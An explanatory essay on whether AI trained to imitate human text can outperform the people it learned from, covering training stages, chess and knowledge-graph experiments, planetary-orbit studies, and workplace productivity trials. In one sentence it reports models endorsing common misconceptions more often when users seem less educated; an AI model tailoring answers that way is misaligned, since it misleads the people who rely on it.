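# Whether useful AI requires novel capability beyond imitating human-generated data

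## What would it mean for an AI to go beyond the human data it learned from?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust it until its predictions fit that text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do the software agents that now write code and carry out research tasks. Because these models start out by imitating human writing, people have long disagreed over whether they can do anything better than the people they learned from, and whether they need to in order to be worth paying for.

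The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. Developers train a model in several ways, and only some of them are imitation. "Average", "better than humans", "useful" and "new" can also each mean several things, and an answer that is right for one meaning can be wrong for another.

### How developers train a language model

Samuel Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compared pre-training, the first stage of training, to autocomplete. The model reads a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and training then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. The usual penalty for a guess is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word, or about 0.7 for a word given 50% and about 4.6 for a word given 1%. According to the *International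 AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital call it Canberra and 30% call it Sydney. The model then scores best by giving Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%. This is imitation in the strict sense, because the model is scored on how well it reproduces what people wrote, with no separate measure of whether what they wrote was any good. Imitation is still demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs the procedure for long multiplication when it has to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and needs some grasp of what the people in a web forum quarrel want when it has to continue the quarrel.

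Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. When given an instruction, it tends to write more of the instruction. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations by collecting good answers to sample requests, often from paid writers or experts, and training the model to predict them. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical treatment of generative models, describes this stage as the same prediction loss applied to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, which shapes how the model responds more than it adds raw ability. The model is still imitating people, but now it imitates those who wrote the demonstrations. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) suggested that paid writers who are not experts may pull the model away from the niche knowledge a specialist would have supplied.

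Training on human ratings teaches a model to meet the standard of human judgement rather than to imitate human writing. People judge answers that the model has written, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which attempts that score well become more likely) moves the model towards the answers they prefer. People can often recognise a good summary that they could not have written. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which readers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been working to the raters' criteria, which would make the comparison a little unfair.

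In the last stage, people no longer do the scoring either. The model is trained on a verifiable reward, which is a score that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. The model might write sixteen attempts at a problem, of which a checker finds two that are right, and the training then makes attempts like those two more likely. *Controllable AI* gives the objective as the highest expected reward over the model's own outputs, with no human text in it. Human data still determines which attempts the model makes at first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. That is true of any single round, but each round changes the attempts that the next one starts from, so the limit on one round doesn't settle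 where a model ends up after thousands.

*Controllable AI* still describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to imitate human data, as by far the largest stage of training. But Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had used more computation on the post-training of its coding model (everything after pre-training) than had gone into pre-training the base model. Although this is only one coding model, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that since January 2025, improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

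Some training data also comes from AI models. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models, along with web text and private datasets, among the training material in the technical document for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model that learns to predict another model's output is imitating, but if trial and error had already improved that other model, the output being imitated may be something no person ever wrote.

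### What "the average of the training data" could mean

In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to the mystique of "asking an AI". In a post that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Karpathy suggested thinking of it as asking "the average data labeler", meaning the people whom companies pay to write and grade example answers. This fairly describes fine-tuning on demonstrations, but it leaves out the much larger body of text that a model learns from in pre-training, and it predates the large-scale use of verifiable rewards. The word "average" is also ambiguous.

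Suppose five authors each write down how many weeks a kitchen renovation takes, and their answers are 4, 4, 6, 8 and 28. The true figure is 8. The mean answer is 10, the most common answer is 4, and an answer sampled at random could be any of the five. If "average" refers to the authors and not to their answers, the average author is the one in the middle when they are ranked by accuracy. That author wrote 4, which is four weeks too low.

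A well-trained base model gives each answer about as often as the authors did, so it gives 4 two times in five. With no adjustment, a single reply is a random sample from those answers. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer, makes it give 4 nearly every time. No single reply will ever be the mean of 10, because nobody wrote it, but you could calculate it from a hundred replies. The median author has no special influence on the answer, since pre-training doesn't rank authors by skill.

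Published text is usually better than what its writers would say off the cuff, because it has gone through drafts and often an editor. People also write mostly about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question about water will sound like a hydrologist rather than an average person, in Cunningham's example, and on insects it will sound like an entomologist. He shows in a simple formal model that a machine that learns from two people knows more than either if each writes only about what they have observed. He conjectures that if both write about everything, the machine's answers will fall halfway between theirs, and it will do worse than each person on what that person has observed. His counterexample is astrology, which believers write about most. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in 2023, it listed their traits as fact.

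The prompt also matters because it selects whom the model imitates. Marks and colleagues describe a pre-trained model as something like an author with a large cast of characters, in which the text so far determines who speaks next. If the prompt begins a speech in the style of Barack Obama, the model continues as Obama. On their account, post-training refines one character, a helpful "Assistant", that most users then talk to. (Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, allows that longer post-training may make models less like any such character.) This selection can also make answers less accurate. Bowman described models that were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed less educated.

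### Four standards for beating humans

Cunningham wrote down four standards for what "better than humans" could mean, each of which compares the machine's error with a different human error. He measures error as the squared difference between an answer and the truth, averaged over the questions.

In an invented example, a bridge and a dam are both 100 metres high, and three people estimate their heights. Ana, who knows bridges, says 103 for the bridge and 115 for the dam. Ben, who knows dams, says 115 and 103. Cleo, who knows a little about both, says 94 for each. Ana's squared errors are 9 and 225, which average 117. Ben's average is also 117, and Cleo's is 36. The last column of the table shows what happens if Cleo instead overestimates by the same amount and says 106.

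| Standard | The machine's error must be no larger than | Cleo says 94 | Cleo says 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individuals' errors | 90 | 90 |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | 16 | 64 |
| Strong | the error of the best individual overall | 36 | 36 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best individual on each question | 9 | 9 |

A machine that estimates 105 in both cases has an error of 25, which beats the typical individual and Cleo, the best of the three. If Cleo says 94, the average of everyone's answers is 104, which beats the machine. If Cleo says 106, the average rises to 108 and the machine beats it. The result changes because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that everyone shares. This is why Cunningham notes that nobody can rank the medium and strong standards in general.

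The super-strong standard is closest to what people usually mean by going beyond human data. A machine that copied Ana on bridges and Ben on dams would only tie with it, at 9. To do better, the machine would have to come closer to the truth on some question than anyone it learned from. Cunningham thought imitation could easily meet the other three standards by averaging out noise and pooling specialists' knowledge. He derived five mechanisms in all, some of which might meet the super-strong standard.

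On some tasks, such as interpreting a sentence, a machine could not do better than competent readers, because a sentence means roughly what they take it to mean. Where the truth doesn't depend on human judgment, a test may still fail to show that a machine has done better than people. Many image benchmarks use human labels as the answer key, so a machine that correctly saw no dog where the labeller saw one would lose a mark. Cunningham's remedy was to build tests on facts known some other way, for instance by photographing new dogs.

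### Useful to whom, and new in what sense

AI can be useful in at least three senses. In the first, it is worth paying for, perhaps because it answers customers' emails tolerably well at a low price. This requires nothing that a competent clerk couldn't do. In a stricter sense, AI is useful only if it makes the whole economy produce more. It can meet the first standard for years without meeting the second. Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying in February that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". According to the same article, investment in a new general-purpose technology may hide its early gains, so Slok's remark doesn't show that the buyers were wrong, but it does show that sales figures are not a measure of growth. In the third sense, AI is useful when it solves a problem that nobody could solve before, which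 can matter enormously to a science even if nobody would buy the solution.

Novelty comes in degrees. The lowest is a new combination of known things, such as a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show, which Cunningham gives as a task that arguably no human could do unaided. A higher degree is a new solution to a problem that nobody has solved, though somebody has already stated it and what would count as solving it. Another is a new question, which requires noticing that there is something to ask.

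Sceptics about machine discovery mostly doubt that AI can come up with new questions. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, grants that a computer in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can find things that humans cannot, and gives protein folding as a prime example. But he denies that it can invent the language a scientific community needs for problems it did not foresee. He illustrates this with BACON, a 1980s program whose admirers credited it with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, and people had decided what counted as data. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* ("AIs can't jump"), reported a similar view from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who holds that current models cannot make the intellectual leap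 to a new idea. Anthropic's own tests give this view some support, as the company listed "weak novel ideation" among the shortcomings of its model Mythos 5.1 in biology. Still, claims about new questions are hard to test, because no answer key exists. For the same reason, the skill is hard to train with a verifiable reward, a method very well suited to posed problems with checkable answers.

### The main positions

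Some people think imitation is enough to capture most of AI's value. They can cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument that AI's economic value lies mainly in automating ordinary work. Others think imitation has a limit that matters, which is close to the view of David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning who want machines to learn mainly from their own experience. A third group thinks imitation has no firm limit. This is compatible with the first view, because imitation could have no firm limit and still make money without being pushed very far.

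Bowman gave an early version of the no-ceiling view in 2023, when he wrote that human performance on a task "isn't an upper bound" on what a language model can do. He argued that models train on far more text than any person sees, and that reinforcement learning teaches them helpful behaviour that no human has to demonstrate. Only the first reason applies to models trained purely by imitation. He also pointed out that models already seemed much better than people at guessing the next word, the task they are pre-trained on.

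A bolder version appears in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its example, a model must predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal each night in the late 1500s. Brahe recorded the position of Mars without finding the law behind its motion, but a model that found the law would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. The argument is sound, because a record can contain more than its writer understood, but it shows only that training rewards finding the law, not that a real model will find it. The same page cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

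## Can a model trained only to imitate outperform the people it imitates?

The Brahe example suggests that imitation puts no limit on a model's performance, but there is an equally simple argument that it does. A model that faithfully reproduces its sources will also reproduce their mistakes, so it's hard to see how it could outperform the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a version of this argument and then shows how easily a model can exceed the limit.

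### The ceiling and its two assumptions

Suppose several experts share a pool of questions, and one of them, chosen uniformly at random, answers each question. A model trains on unlimited answers from them and fits the data perfectly, so it gives each answer exactly as often as the group does. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. If three chess players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model finds it in 60%. The model can't beat the best player because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

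This is Proposition 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper. They use "transcendence" for the opposite outcome, in which a model outscores the best of the experts who produced its data.

The proof is correct, but it rests on two assumptions that need not hold for a real language model. The first is that the model replies by sampling from the probabilities it learned, and the second is that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. If either assumption fails, the model can exceed the limit set by the proof.

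### Majority voting through low temperature

The first assumption no longer holds when the temperature is lowered. The usual method raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before the rescaling.

If 40% of players find the good move in a chess position and the rest split evenly over six bad ones, at 10% each, a model that samples from these probabilities plays the good move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives the good move a weight of 0.16 and each bad one 0.01, so the model plays the good move 0.16/0.22 of the time, or about 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature in effect has the players vote on each move. If the good move wins the vote in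 position after position, with different players finding it each time, the model plays well throughout although no single player does.

The vote can also go wrong when most players share a mistake. If 60% of them make the same one, sampling at a temperature of 1 is right 40% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 cuts that to about 31%, and always choosing the most common answer is never right. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when a model that always gave its top answer would beat the best expert. Whether it would depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same ones.

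The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that a model can outperform the people it imitates, using Francis Galton's ox as an example. In 1906, 787 visitors to a fair guessed the animal's weight, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds too high. The post concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of its individual members. A commenter replied that this helps only where random noise is what limits people, and that bias might be most of what limits them. The ox may be a lucky example, since fairgoers had little reason to be wrong in the same direction, whereas people who write about diet or economics often have one.

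Sampling at low temperature can even make a model outperform a single teacher. Suppose a player makes the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the 30 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 71% and every other move has 1%, so the model's top choice is always right. This is the simplest case that Zhang and colleagues prove, and it relies on the strong assumption that the teacher's mistakes are truly random.

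### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by drawing on about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500, with higher ratings for stronger players. The models learned to predict the next characters in a written list of moves. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

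The researchers then rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish, 100 games at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 didn't pass its cap at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the researchers compared the moves it made at low temperature with those it would have sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players usually lose, which is to play reasonably for a while and then make a blunder that decides the game. Because different players blunder in different places,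 the vote removes the blunders.

The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its data was not diverse enough. They measured how widely players spread their moves in common positions, on a scale from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (they spread evenly over all the legal moves). The spread was widest in the games capped at 1000 and narrowest in those capped at 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 is something like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy player rated 2000, because the mistakes that better players still make are ones they share.

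That may well be right, but the evidence is limited. It comes from only three models, and the measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique. None of the models got much beyond a rating of 1500, but that could also be because such a small model can't play much better from a bare list of moves.

Chess also suits voting because players who choose the same move write it the same way. In prose, people can word one correct answer in many ways, which splits its vote. Zhang and colleagues did find that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that the mechanism carries over to text, but not that the models outperform the people who wrote their training data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the chess result is no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable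 of devising".

### Choosing the right expert

The ceiling's other assumption is that every expert is equally likely to have answered any question. This is false of human writing, since lawyers write most of the text about law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can outperform all its sources. Skill denoising is the voting just described. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know into an answer that none of them had.

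Selection works without changing the temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. The lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes the rest, and the proportions are reversed for medicine. A model that imitates this text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in each field. On an even mix of legal and medical questions, it therefore scores 82%, while the lawyer and the doctor each score 70%.

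Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any such case with two experts must meet. For each question, how much better the first expert is than the second is multiplied by how much more likely the first is to have written the answer. The average of these products must be greater than zero. For the lawyer and the doctor, the product on law is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. On medicine, both factors are negative, so the product is again 0.24. If each wrote half the text in both fields, the product would be zero and the model would score 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, the model would score 58%, worse than either expert.

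The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is also good at medicine, scoring 80% to the doctor's 85%. The average product is still positive, but the model now scores 83% overall, below the lawyer's 85%. When one person is good at nearly everything, mixing in other people's answers can make the model worse than that person.

### Experiments with invented facts

To test all three modes, Abreu and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the real names with fictional ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then created artificial experts, each with its own copy of the graph in which some facts were right and others named the wrong person, place or thing. Each expert wrote short paragraphs from its copy. The researchers trained a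 language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a given share of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 experts name the correct capital, while the other 80 spread their answers across many wrong ones, so the correct one is the most common answer even without a majority. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%, as the ceiling argument implies.

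To test selection, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 small fields and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 5% of the facts in a field wrote down only 5% of that field's facts. At the loosest, the same expert wrote down 24%. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph. Accuracy fell as the experts strayed further from their fields. But even the loosest setting was fairly strict, because experts were still up to five times as likely to write down a fact from a field they had mastered as one from a field they knew nothing about. People writing online may not hold back this much.

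Generalisation was much harder. If one expert knows which country a composer came from, and another knows that country's currency, neither can name the currency of the composer's country. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on single facts from all the experts and on 80,000 two-step questions of this kind, each of which a single expert could answer. The model then correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could answer, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so it was failing to combine them.

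Letting the model write out the intermediate step ("the composer came from...") raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because once the country is written down, the second step is an ordinary question that some expert could have answered. This matters because real models often reason at length in writing before they answer, and a chain of ordinary steps can lead to a conclusion that none of the writers had reached.

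### Which mechanisms can beat the best person on every question

Selection can't make the model better at law than the lawyer, who answers 90% of legal questions correctly, even though the model's overall accuracy of 82% is higher than the lawyer's or the doctor's. Going beyond human data in the strict sense requires beating the best person on each question, which is the super-strong standard. The five mechanisms Cunningham derived differ in whether they can meet it.

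| Mechanism | Nearest mode in Abreu and colleagues | Best result on a single question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Denoising | A tie with whoever was right |
| Specialisation | Selection | A tie with the right specialist |
| Interpolation | Generalisation | Better than anyone |
| Different priors | None | Better than anyone |
| Tacit knowledge | None | Better than anyone |

Voting can only choose an answer that somebody gave, and specialisation can only rely on someone who knows it. An average of numbers can be closer to the truth than every guess in it, but a single reply isn't an average, as the kitchen renovation example showed.

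Cunningham uses "interpolation" to mean combining different people's information. In a simplified version of the example in his formal model, Ana and Ben both know that a three-course dinner costs 60 euros. Ana also knows that it costs 40 without the wine, and Ben knows that it costs 52 without the dessert. Neither knows the price without wine or dessert. A computer that has seen all their notes can work out that the wine costs 20 and the dessert 8, so the dinner would cost 32 without them. This assumes that the prices add up, but if they do, the computer can answer a question that neither Ana nor Ben could.

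Clear cases in real models were harder to find. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no sharply defined question that a language model could answer and no person could. His closest example was GPT-3's Catalan. The model was trained on only 35 million words of Catalan, 0.02% of its training text, and still answered questions in it fairly well. It could presumably provide information in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew, because it had learned it from text in other languages. That is useful, although someone already knew each piece of that information.

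A prior is an assumption about what patterns to expect, made before looking at the data. If a computer's prior suits the problem better than a person's, it can find a pattern in the same records that the person missed. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas using a few cues made better clinical judgments than experts did. But in his linear model, a computer that has the same prior as one person and learns from everything that person observed will answer every question just as that person would. If the person wrote down only part of what they observed, the computer will do worse.

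Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't explain, such as how to recognise a good summary that they couldn't have written. A model that has learned to predict people's judgments has acquired this knowledge by imitation, and a computer can use the model to search for the summary that people would like best. The search goes beyond imitation, and in practice developers often do it with reinforcement learning, so this mechanism only weakly supports the claim that *pure* imitation can outperform the people imitated.

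### A rule that was missing from the data

Sceptics often say that neural networks only handle new cases that resemble old ones. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, calls this interpolation, using the word more narrowly than Cunningham does. Gray built a task in which interpolation provably gives the wrong answer.

The task uses a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and otherwise it becomes 0. The rule gives an output for each of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Gray hid one output during training. Suppose it was the output for 101, which is 0. The three patterns that differ from 101 in only one cell are 001, 111 and 100, and the output for all three is 1. Any method that guesses from the nearest examples will therefore wrongly guess 1.

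Training never scored a small two-layer transformer's predictions at places where the hidden pattern occurred. But the model had to predict four steps ahead, so a wrong output for that pattern at one step led to wrong values at the next, which training did score. A separate calculation confirmed that two steps were always enough to determine the hidden output and one step never was. In the first set of runs, the model recovered the missing output in 8 of 80. Gray then trained longer on the patterns that had failed, and the model succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. On a related rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the model predicted four steps ahead, and none did when it predicted one.

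So the data contained the output's consequences but never the output itself. Similarly, every entry in Brahe's journal depends on the law of planetary motion, though the journal never includes the law itself.

A toy example like this can disprove the claim that transformers can never do this, because one success is enough. It can't show how often large models do it when they learn from human text, and Gray says plainly that it is a proof of possibility, not of performance. The toy's data was error-free because an exact rule generated it. The model also began to recover the hidden output only once it got about 85% of the visible outputs right, and human writing may be too inconsistent to get a model that far on many subjects.

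The training was also unusual because corrections flowed back through the model's own chain of predictions. A second task used ordinary word-by-word training. The model had to identify two operations from a line of numbers, and its training data included 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the four missing pairs that Gray studied most closely, the model was right between 28% and 73% of the time, while the methods based on similarity were right at most 18% of the time. Each individual operation appeared in the training data, so this is closer to combining known parts, as in the example of the composer's currency, than to finding a rule nobody had seen.

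### Is predicting people harder than being one?

The Brahe example belongs to a broader argument in Yudkowsky (2023), *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. To write the line "8,633 = 89 × 97", you can pick two prime numbers and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Similarly, scientists can write a results section by reporting what happened in an experiment, but a model predicting that section has to foresee what happened. The argument also applies to human error, since an actress who could predict exactly which mistakes you'll make wouldn't have to be as error-prone as you are.

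People are bad at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people make 18,530 guesses on passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and about five hours of practice didn't help. Some of the gap came from the awkward way models split words into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

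This result shows that a model trained by imitation can far exceed people at predicting the next word, the task it was trained on. But a model with 125 million parameters can be superhuman at that task and still be very bad at the tasks people care about, such as writing. It can gain a lot of accuracy just by learning how often each rare name or stock phrase turns up.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also criticized the argument itself. The post calls the training task "harder than being an actual human", and several readers objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Their objection left intact the more modest claim that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. One commenter pointed out that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. The claim is still a good reply to anyone who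 thinks human data must limit a model to human ability. But, as with the Brahe example, a reward for improving doesn't guarantee that a model will improve.

Some of what people write is also impossible to predict. In the discussion under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, someone proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it to write those of 2020. Another reader answered that a paper may describe a bacterium nobody had yet found, which no amount of intelligence could deduce from earlier papers. Someone replied that the model would still gain by getting right whatever could be pieced together. Both points seem correct to me, provided that the amount that can be pieced together can vary widely between fields.

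Training a model to imitate people could give it knowledge that no person has and also teach it to leave that knowledge out of its answers. Cunningham compares two prompts. One asks where Venus will be on 16 June, and the other begins a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If a model had found a pattern that astronomers missed, it should complete the record correctly but still answer the question using the astronomers' mistaken theory, because that is what a person would write.

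### What happened when researchers tried it with planets

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates what is possible in principle from what current methods achieve. As a warning, it cites a study of orbits, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest, which should be easy for a model that already works with Newton's law, but it did badly. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't involve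 distance.

The same study offers an explanation based on the board game Othello. The researchers took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning whatever is enough to predict, which can be less than an accurate picture of the underlying situation.

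In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to a design choice. The earlier model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so they added random noise to the training inputs, which taught the model to recover from its own mistakes. A model given the last 100 positions then worked out the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler had, and they could read that shape almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When they gave the model only the last two positions, they found Newton's forces there instead.

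This result supports the Brahe argument more than the first study does, since a general-purpose network did find a law from positions alone. But the model that found Kepler's ellipses predicted better than the one that found Newton's forces, so training on prediction alone would have favoured Kepler. The researchers got Newton only by restricting the model's input, and they chose the restriction because they knew what Newton's law requires. They also had to know what to look for inside the network, which doesn't output a law. And the simulated data placed the sun at the centre, whereas Brahe recorded the planets as they appear from a moving Earth and believed that the sun went round it.

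A fairer test would use a language model trained only on text written before some discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one such model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie's makers avoided the newest software for reading scanned pages, because it can insert modern facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, since a model that is right about events after its cutoff may have trained on later text. If Talkie derived a result from the 1930s, researchers would first have to rule out a leak of later text into its training data.

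## How useful is AI that only matches what competent people already do?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from a customer-support assistant that a software company began using in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It suggested replies much like those the company's better agents already wrote, and agents solved more problems when they used it.

### A tool that copied the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. An AI assistant followed the chat and suggested replies or linked to relevant company documentation. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions, and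 on average they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually because only two people could train agents to use it and the budget was limited. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each agent's work after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Agents had been solving 1.97 problems an hour, and the tool added 0.30, a gain of 15%. A comparison that ignored differences between agents put the gain at 24%, so some of the 24% came from who received the tool and how experienced they were. Managers decided the order in which agents got the tool, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An earlier pilot gave the tool to a random half of about 50 agents, with similar results, but the researchers had no data on the other half and had to compare the first half with everyone else.

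The effect varied widely among agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved about as many an hour as before, with no significant change, but they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and those customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

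The tool's training explains much of this pattern. Its maker fine-tuned GPT-3 on recorded conversations, labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to conversations by top performers. Suppose three agents solve 70%, 80% and 90% of their problems. A model that imitates all three equally solves 80%, by the same averaging argument that sets the ceiling on pure imitation. If the best agent's conversations get eight times as much weight as each of the others', the model solves 87%. The first two agents would do better by following it, and the third would do slightly worse.

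The tool imitated the company's best staff more than its average staff. Its training went beyond pure imitation, because someone had measured which chats went well, and the maker also trained it to prefer empathetic and well-documented replies. But the measurements mostly selected among things people had already done. The tool did not need to solve problems that nobody in the support department could solve.

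Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that good habits spread. Among agents with the tool, the similarity between the writing of the most and least skilled rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the less skilled agents' writing changed more. The researchers call this only suggestive, since agents' writing can also change when customers ask about different things. Stronger evidence comes from system crashes. During these, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such gain. Crashes were rare, so these estimates are noisy.

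The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening chats by about 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so advice about passwords helps little. On the rarest problems, the tool had few examples to learn from and shortened chats by about 11%. How much a tool helps therefore depends on the gap between what it can do and what its user can do, so the same tool can be very useful to one person and useless to another.

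The researchers estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours. New agents with the tool were also about 40% less likely to leave, although this comparison is less reliable than the main one. Lower turnover could save a lot of money, since the industry estimates that replacing an American agent costs $10,000 to $20,000.

However, the best agents came to follow the suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though their work got slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the tool will have fewer good answers to new problems to learn from.

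### Workplace trials with other results

The finding about top agents may extend beyond one company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found evidence that AI can disrupt how top-performing agents work.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced a more balanced mix. The model supplied the kind of knowledge a colleague from another department would have had.

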